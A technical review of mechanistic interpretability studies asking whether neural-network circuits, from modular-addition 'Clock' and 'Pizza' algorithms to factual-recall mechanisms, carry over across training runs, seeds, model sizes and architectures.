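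Networks trained on this task often place the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ gets the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/n$ and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets the spacing. On an ordinary clock face, $n$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so each hour takes up 30°. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from this circle.

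The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which makes 420°, the same direction as 60°, where 2 is. Each candidate answer $c$ gets the score

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is 1 for the right answer, 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this.

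The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is in the direction of 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, in the direction of either 30° or 210°. Doubling either angle leads to 60° and so to the answer 2. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score is

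$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6, the right answer scores 0.87 and its neighbours score 0.75. 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores 0. Networks can compensate by combining several circles with different frequencies.

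Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition with $n = 59$. In a transformer whose attention was fixed to be uniform, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. This network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. A transformer with ordinary attention answered every sum correctly with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between the two numbers. When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as it increased, and wider networks switched at higher strengths.

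On this evidence, networks trained on the same data, with perfect accuracy, could use different algorithms, which contradicts even weak universality. The two algorithms also didn't account for everything the networks learned, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles.

### One algorithm or several?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks work differently. They examined hundreds of newly trained networks, and a Pizza and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all neurons with the same frequency instead of studying each neuron separately, and plotted each group's inputs for every possible sum.

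In both published networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Adding pairs of points on a circle produces a disc like this, whereas adding their angles would keep every result on the circle. So the network thought to be a Clock was combining its inputs as a Pizza network does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

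Another type of network receives the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first. Its points did form a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), which keeps the two numbers separate. A linear map can flatten this torus into the disc, so the researchers count both as versions of one representation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reached a similar conclusion from a more abstract description. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and combining several frequencies singles one out.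 On this account, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm.

A description can be so abstract that it fits every network that solves the task. Any two networks that add correctly, for example, share the algorithm "add the numbers and take the remainder". But McCracken and colleagues used their description to predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Clock, Pizza and plain MLP networks all followed this pattern, which is evidence that the description identifies something they really have in common.

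The disc is more direct evidence against two separate algorithms, because it concerns what the networks compute. Even so, Zhong and colleagues' two examples differed in how strongly their scores depended on the distance between the inputs, and the reanalysis found small but statistically reliable differences between the two architectures. The evidence from the disc also covers only modular addition.

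### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network converts the two inputs into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

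$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when undoing $c$ exactly cancels the combined operation. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations. To compute 8 + 6, the network rotates by 240° and then by 180°. Undoing the rotation for 2 brings everything back to the start and gives a trace of 2. Undoing the rotation for 3 leaves a difference of 30° and gives 1.73.

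Most groups have several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any combination that identifies the answer. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, changing only the random seed. The networks most often learned two sets, typically the same two, but some learned different sets or more than two. Networks trained on six other groups also fitted the general algorithm but varied in which matrices they learned. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

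In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm, based on subgroups. A typical neuron is inactive if the combined shuffle moves a certain card to a certain place. Otherwise, it raises the scores of all the shuffles that do not make that move. Many neurons together rule out every answer but one.

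Both descriptions were partly right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that individual neurons had the properties described in both papers, but that neither paper explained how the neurons work together. They proposed an account that includes both sets of properties and tested it with proofs. A program should be able to use a good explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input.

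For 45 of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, a proof based on the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. Proofs based on the subgroup explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. That explanation could still be correct, because its translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they found departures from their account in many of the others. Although all 100 networks had the same architecture and task, an explanation of one does not automatically hold for another.

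They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network for which the subgroup explanation could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as before. Two networks can therefore pass the same intervention tests without sharing the algorithm the tests were meant to confirm.

But the choice of matrices may be less arbitrary than it first appeared. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks favoured one set of 4 × 4 matrices over another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the favoured set and at least 100 for the other. It may be possible to predict which representations are common across many networks, even if nobody can predict which ones a single network will learn.

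These networks learned a single operation, so their training was very different from a language model's. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for both ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The August question is the sum 8 + 6 = 2 again, but Llama has no separate mechanism for addition modulo 12, as someone applying the explanation of the small networks directly to it would have expected.

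### Comparing models without interpreting them first

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to describe it. Such a test would make disputes over how to describe algorithms matter less. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

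No one can list every possible implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one model into those of another, in both directions.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

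If the models share an interpretation, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. With $p$ for the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives a score of 1, the strongest sign of equivalence, while a $p$ of 0.9 gives 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list, and two counted its entries. Different implementations of the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected degrees of similarity.

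They then applied it to the John and Mary task. Earlier studies had concluded that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a 160-million-parameter Pythia model is equivalent to one with 2.8 billion parameters, as these results suggest, researchers could study the small model and apply the explanation to the large one.

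The method requires a circuit, though not a description of the algorithm. It creates variants by altering everything outside the circuit, so any mistakes in the circuit affect the result. A low score is also hard to interpret. Two of Chughtai and colleagues' networks with different sets of matrices follow the same general algorithm, but they would probably score low because no linear map converts one set into the other. The gap between GPT-2 and Pythia could likewise reflect different representations as well as different algorithms.

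Another approach is to search for a shared circuit in both models at once. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, extend the cross-layer transcoder to cover two large vision models jointly. They call the results Universal Circuits. For each pair of models, they found the sparse features that both models' circuits use to recognise a class such as "rabbit". A few hundred shared features were typically enough to produce 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models.

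Hundreds of other features were available to both models, but only one model's circuit kept them. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the models weighting the same concepts differently.

They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the accuracy figures, because joint training favors describing both models with the same features. It would be useful to test the method on two models known to work differently, as Sun and Toneva did with sorting and counting. If the shared features still accounted for 90% of the accuracy, the high figures would be weak evidence that the models' own computations match.

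## Circuits across training checkpoints, random seeds and model sizes

The least demanding test of whether a circuit carries over compares models that share an architecture and training data but differ in training length, random starting weights or size. Most of this evidence comes from the Pythia models, which span many sizes. All were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and each has 154 saved checkpoints.

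### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- the John and Mary task
- verb agreement, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"
- completing a span of years with a later year
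- choosing the pronoun "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"

For each model and checkpoint, they scored the connections with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the John and Mary task.

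The heads in these roles then changed. In Pythia-160M, L4 H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. L5 H9 was the main successor head, a type of head that reads an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and promotes the next one. It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11 H0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance stayed about the same.

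To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the John and Mary circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M and tested its three main steps at other checkpoints. The steps broadly match those in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, redirecting the name movers and writing the answer. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads also help with the last step by lowering the wrong name's logit. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads afresh from their behaviour and their effect on the answer. They scored each step as

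$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in the proposed step}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could supply the same signal}}$$

If ablating everything earlier heads send to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating only what the S-inhibition heads send lowers it by 1.4, the score is 70%.

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that affect the answer directly. They stayed stable when individual heads changed roles, and they were high in the larger models too. But the circuits were not identical, since Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models.

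This is good evidence that the types of head and the links between them persist, even when the particular heads change. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm persists, since a score of 50% means that other heads account for half of the effect. The test also covered only checkpoints at which every type of head had already appeared, so it could not detect a different method earlier in training.

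Tigges and colleagues also compared which heads and MLP blocks were in the circuits at different checkpoints. Overlap was higher and steadier in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap between repeated extractions from a single finished model, so some of this change may come from the search method.

All four tasks are simple enough for small models, and all the models belong to one family. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

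### A verb-agreement circuit that shrinks and moves

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement in more detail in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They followed individual neurons as well as heads in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. They paired each prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet", with a version that changed the subject's number, "The keys to the cabinet".

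Their measure is the agreement gap $G$, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms for the original prompt. For a set of components, they define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

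$G_{\text{ablated}}$ is the gap after mean ablation. $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the gap after replacing the components' activity with their activity on the partner prompt, and $G_{\text{partner}}$ is the gap when the model runs on the partner prompt. A sufficiency of 1 means swapping these components has the same effect on the gap as changing the prompt's subject.

The models learned agreement within 2,000 training steps (about 4 billion tokens) out of 143,000. Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of the sentence pairs at that point and on 94.8% at the end. The circuit changed much more than its accuracy did. The second column of the table shows how many MLP neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both measures, starting with those that relevance patching ranked highest. The other columns give the lower of the two measures for each of the three main heads.

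| Training step | Subject neurons | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Most of the shrinking happened early, and 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were still in the final set. But Yao and colleagues altered neurons one at a time while holding a head's input fixed, and found that the main head carrying their signal to the answer position changed from L15 H7 to L13 H7. An intervention on L15 H7 that strongly affected the verb at step 5,000 would therefore have little effect by the end of training.

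Eight of the ten Pythia-410M versions trained normally, and their number of subject neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which nearly all of their subject neurons were different. One of these had relied on 12 neurons at step 50,000. None of the 12 remained in its final set, although its performance on agreement had not declined, so stable performance does not mean that a model still uses the same neurons.

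Yao and colleagues also built a small circuit by hand for the fully trained Pythia-1B. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, L13 H7 carries the number to the answer position, and eight late neurons adjust the verb forms, though five of these work against the right answer. Ablating the circuit reduced the average agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in its activity from the partner prompts changed the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the partner prompts themselves, a sufficiency of 83%.

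The researchers had found the circuit using one sentence template, then tested it on others:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing after the subject | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
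| Sentences from Wikipedia | "The walls of the nave" | 73% | 82% |
| Original template with an adverb | "The guard near the doctors often" | Not reported | 42% |

The circuit's activity can also be moved between templates. Activity from sentences with relative clauses controlled the verb in the original template, with a sufficiency of 95% to 97%. Activity from the shortest sentences was less effective in the longer ones, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%.

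The adverb result shows a limit of the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that its late neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. The circuit is also one of several routes for the number signal, since L15 H2 and neurons at the preposition carry some of it too.

### How training data affects the mechanism

A model can also change its method during training without a visible change in accuracy. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch so that they could control the data. Each prompt contained three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and the model had to add a third to repeat the pattern. If the tokens were words, "cat dog dog red blue" should continue with "blue".

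A model could solve this with a symbolic mechanism, which represents a token's role, A or B, separately from the token itself. To test for one, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between these averages to new prompts, at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switched to the other pattern's answer.

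More varied training data led to higher flip rates. With two patterns, the flip rate was 5% when the vocabulary had 100 tokens and close to 100% when it had 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two, with the vocabulary still at 100 tokens, raised the rate to 95%.

In another experiment, each token appeared in only one role in some models' training data. These models still had nearly perfect accuracy on test prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to 0%, compared with 98% for models trained on every token in both roles. High accuracy therefore did not show which mechanism a model had learned.

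Li and Webb measured these flip rates when the models first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Two checkpoints with similar accuracy can therefore use different methods. This is compatible with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found, because they studied other tasks and began testing only after the circuit had formed.

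A second task is closer to the symbol binding that multiple-choice questions require. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall", so it has to link each name to the word that follows it. The trained transformers gave each pair a shared identifier that did not depend on the tokens in it. The flip rate for these identifiers fell from 100% to 44% when training tied every token to a single role, and it was 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens.

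Plain MLP networks without attention also reached flip rates of 100% on both tasks. Li and Webb conclude that whether symbolic mechanisms emerge depends more on the diversity of the data than on the architecture. The evidence for language models is indirect, however, because the small transformers detected the pattern with heads like those in pretrained models but applied it to the new tokens differently. A low flip rate also shows only that this intervention failed, since the model might represent roles in a form that a single average difference does not capture.

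### Random seeds

A random seed determines a model's starting weights. If circuits vary between seeds, a circuit found in one published model may be an accident of a single training run. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small usually do not know whether it exists with another seed, in GPT-2 medium or earlier in training. *PolyPythias* (2025) made this easier to check by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes.

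In an early study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity was most similar across 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with these matches was at least 0.5 above a random baseline. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

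Many of the universal neurons had clear roles, such as responding to a particular letter. Models trained from different seeds also shared a pattern across layers, even though most of their individual neurons had no close match. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a particular group of words became more common, but near the end, neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them. Two models can therefore process answers in similar stages without having the same neurons.

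Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which examined GPT-2 small at three checkpoints for each of five random seeds. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71% between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through training, and more than 80% of them remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had little effect. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small fails the John and Mary task without its later MLP blocks.

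For attention heads, the largest comparison is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, in which Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small transformer. They used 50 seeds for each model with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer model. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention pattern. With $s_{ij}^{(n)}$ for the similarity between head $i$ and head $j$ of run $n$, the stability of head $i$ across $N$ runs is

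$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j s_{ij}^{(n)}$$

where the sum covers the other runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads are in this range, so components that help select an answer may be among the hardest to match between runs. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights smaller, made heads in the deeper models more stable and had almost no effect on the quality of the models' predictions.

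Bali and colleagues compared where heads attend, but not what they copy or whether they matter for a particular task. Two heads that attend mostly to the first token would count as a close match even if their outputs differed on the rare occasions when they were active. The researchers also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity measure for it, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

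Few studies compare answer-selecting circuits across seeds, and the experiment by Yao and colleagues comes closest. In all ten versions of Pythia-410M, a few heads in the last third of the network carried the subject's grammatical number to the answer position. The location of these heads varied, as did how much the role depended on a single head. The strongest head's score at the end of training ranged from 32% to 88%, and in six versions a different head had been strongest at step 2,000. Yao and colleagues built the complete small circuit only for Pythia-1B, so they did not test whether it recurs across seeds.

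Experiments on toy models show that the random seed can affect both which circuit a model learns and how it represents the same information. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the starting weights influenced which of three induction circuits a three-layer transformer learned.

By contrast, Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found the same computation in three one-layer transformers with different seeds. Each had learned to predict a simple random process using only three dimensions of its 64-dimensional activity. These dimensions pointed in almost completely different directions in the three models, so a search for matching directions would have missed the similarity, but after linear alignment the activity along them had an average correlation of about 0.99.

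### Model size

Larger models usually have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues found that the number of components in a model's circuit correlated with the model's size at 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both the John and Mary task and verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. Pythia has only six sizes in the range they studied, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

A small model may also have a cruder version of a larger model's mechanism. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models tell the meanings of a word apart, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models with 14 million and 410 million parameters both had heads that attended from "lamb" to the word before it. When the researchers moved the informative word further away or replaced the adjective with a verb, several heads in the larger model still attended to the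 informative word, but those in the smaller model did so much less reliably. Testing only the original sentences would have made the heads in the two models seem more alike than they were.

Some models are too small to have a mechanism worth comparing. On the repeated sequences that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, Pythia-70M was right only 30% to 67% of the time, while the larger models scored at least 92.9%. Several of the results for Pythia-70M also differed from those for the larger models. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could not reliably match answers to letters, so it would have been a poor model in which to search for the correct letter heads of the 70-billion-parameter version.

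Models of different sizes that can all do a task may represent the relevant information in similar ways. In each of GPT-2 small, medium and large, Schiffman found a single direction in the late layers that controlled verb agreement. Across prompts, the models' positions along these directions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97. High correlations are partly expected, because any directions that separate singular from plural subjects would produce them. The interventions are stronger evidence, because reversing the activity along its direction made each model prefer the wrong verb form.

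## Circuits across architectures and model families

The Pythia models share a design and a training set, so a circuit that recurs in all of them might not recur elsewhere. Comparing models from different developers is a stricter test, but these models usually differ in architecture, data and training recipe at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between their circuits. One common architectural difference also changes what counts as a single attention head.

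### Shared keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values while it generates text.

If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads. Query head $i$ then adds

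$$a_t^{(i)} = \sum_{s \le t} A^{(i)}_{t,s}\, W_O^{(i)} W_V^{(g)} x_s, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $g$ is the number of its key-value head. The attention weights $A^{(i)}$ depend on the head's own queries and the shared keys. Heads in one group can therefore attend to different tokens, but they all extract the same values from any given token.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer. Heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head, and heads 6 to 11 share the other. A paper could therefore use "patching head 6" to describe either of two experiments. Replacing the output of head 6 changes only that head, while replacing the values it reads changes all of heads 6 to 11.

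Software can hide whether a model's query heads share key and value matrices. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, notes that the TransformerLens library copies the shared matrices for each query head so that head numbers work the same way in every model. If a researcher patches only one copy, the heads in a group no longer read the same values, which never happens in the original model.

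Whether researchers measure query heads or key-value heads also affects how concentrated a circuit looks. Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels in their prompts and patched the resulting values into the original run. Three of the 72 key-value heads in layers 21 to 29 accounted for about half of the effect on the answer, and one accounted for a quarter. But when they ablated query heads one at a time at the answer position, no head changed the logit difference by more than about 0.14. The two experiments test different steps, but the results differ partly because each key-value head combines the effects of four query heads.

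### Counting the heads that break a task

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to cause 80% damage on each task.

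| Task | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | No measurable ability | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all three models in the family know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume, because most of them share keys and values in some way.

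However, the counts are not directly comparable, because one ablation removes more of a Qwen model. Venkatesh explains that ablating a key-value head affects every query head that shares it, and six query heads share each one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, the five top-ranked heads for the John and Mary task, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all share one key-value head, so the ranking probably lists the same ablation five times.

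Counting query heads instead changes the comparison with Pythia-1.4B. On the John and Mary task, ablating two heads is enough to break Pythia, while Qwen takes six. On repeated tokens, Pythia takes 22 and Qwen takes between 6 and 36, depending on how many of the ablated heads share keys and values. Pythia still takes clearly more heads than Qwen only on facts, at 36 or 50 compared with six.

The result for facts has a different problem, which is that the decisive head in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0. Ablating that layer's attention reduced accuracy by 97.2% and 92.8%, but heads in layer 0 read the token vectors directly, and every later layer depends on what they write, so removing one might damage almost any ability. To rule this out, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers, which did no harm, but other heads in layer 0 would have been a better control.

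The rankings also suggest that these heads are not specific to one task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 ranks first for both names and facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks are heads 1 and 0 of layer 0, which share a key-value head. A component needed for two such different tasks may serve a general function, like the shared components that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks.

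The smallest Qwen model does not have this bottleneck. Its top head for names is in layer 23 and its top head for facts is in layer 4. But the paper is inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to disrupt this model's factual recall. The results table gives one, and the text gives both one and eight. Venkatesh describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which a single ablation is enough, but if the table is right, a single ablation is also enough in the smallest model.

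The number of ablations needed to reduce Pythia's accuracy also depends heavily on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B lost 80% of its accuracy after four ablations when tested on all the facts it knew, but only after 93 when tested on the easier facts that the smaller models also knew. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the model's circuit changes with difficulty. It could also mean that it takes more ablations to change confident answers, since the average gap between the logits of the right answer and its competitor was 1.10 on the easier facts and 0.65 on the full set.

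Even a fair count could not separate the effect of attention type from the other differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families have different training data, tokenizers and training recipes. The prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences about facts while Qwen answered questions. To isolate the effect of sharing keys and values, researchers would need models that differ only in that respect.

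### Two models with the same layout

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers with 12 heads each and use multi-head attention, so head sharing cannot explain any difference between them. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 12 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each.

Their method calculates how each weight would have to change to improve the answer, averages the result over the paraphrases, and finds the directions of change that different prompts have in common. It then ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. It does not need corrupted prompts. To test a set of components, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with it, measured the change in the logit difference, and compared this change with that for random sets of the same size.

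In Pythia-160M, factual recall was traced to a single head, L9 H4. The head raised the logit difference by 0.30 when the model had to name a capital's country and by 0.39 when it had to name a person's country, but had no reliable effect on the other ten tasks. In the same model, Venkatesh had to ablate 135 of the 144 heads to disrupt factual recall.

These results are compatible if L9 H4 carries information about countries but other heads can compensate for its removal. The tests also use different facts and damage the model in different ways. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with those from corrupted prompts, 10 to 30 heads accounted for nearly all of attention's effect on the two country tasks. A count of 135 heads therefore does not show that factual recall in Pythia is spread over nearly every head.

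Number comparison, in which a model completes a span of years with a later year, looked different in the two models. In GPT-2 small, two heads in layers 9 and 10 were specific to this task. In Pythia-160M, the method selected five heads in layers 5 to 8 and part of a late MLP block. The five heads reliably affected year comparison, but the MLP component's effect was not clearly greater than that of random components.

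One of the tests was also unstable for this task in Pythia. It measures recovery as a share of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, and that gap was so small that scores rose above 1.5 or fell below −0.5, even for random rankings. The evidence for a different mechanism therefore comes mainly from the residual stream test.

When this method fails to find a circuit, the model may still have one. The heads the method selected as specific to the John and Mary task raised the logit difference by 0.67 in GPT-2 small but had almost no effect in Pythia-160M. Yet Tigges and colleagues had found working heads for each main step of the task in that Pythia model.

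### Where models recall facts

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and located factual recall mainly in MLP blocks at the subject's last token. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models knew.

Restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models, as expected from the earlier work. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs had notably large effects.

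A second test produced a different result. The researchers restored the residual stream but kept the output of one layer's attention or MLP block corrupted, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the benefit of restoration.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP block kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
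| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLP blocks matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the importance of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 predicted tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention lowered this count substantially in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The researchers take this as confirmation that these models store facts partly in early attention.

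Another explanation fits the first two tests. Early attention in Qwen could supply information about the subject that MLP blocks then use to retrieve a fact. Restoring attention would then help recall, but keeping the MLP blocks corrupted would still prevent it. The third test doesn't rule this out, because removing that information would also make retrieval fail.

Choe and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation, in which attention only combines the tokens of a longer name. They used 100 prompts whose subjects were a single token, and early attention still mattered more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. So if attention supplies information for the MLP blocks, it must do more than combine a name's tokens.

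Grouped-query attention cannot explain the difference between families, because the Llama models use it too and mostly follow the GPT-2 pattern. Neither MLP size, the number of heads nor vocabulary size consistently predicted which pattern a model followed. DeepSeek's distilled models generally resembled the Qwen or Llama models they started from.

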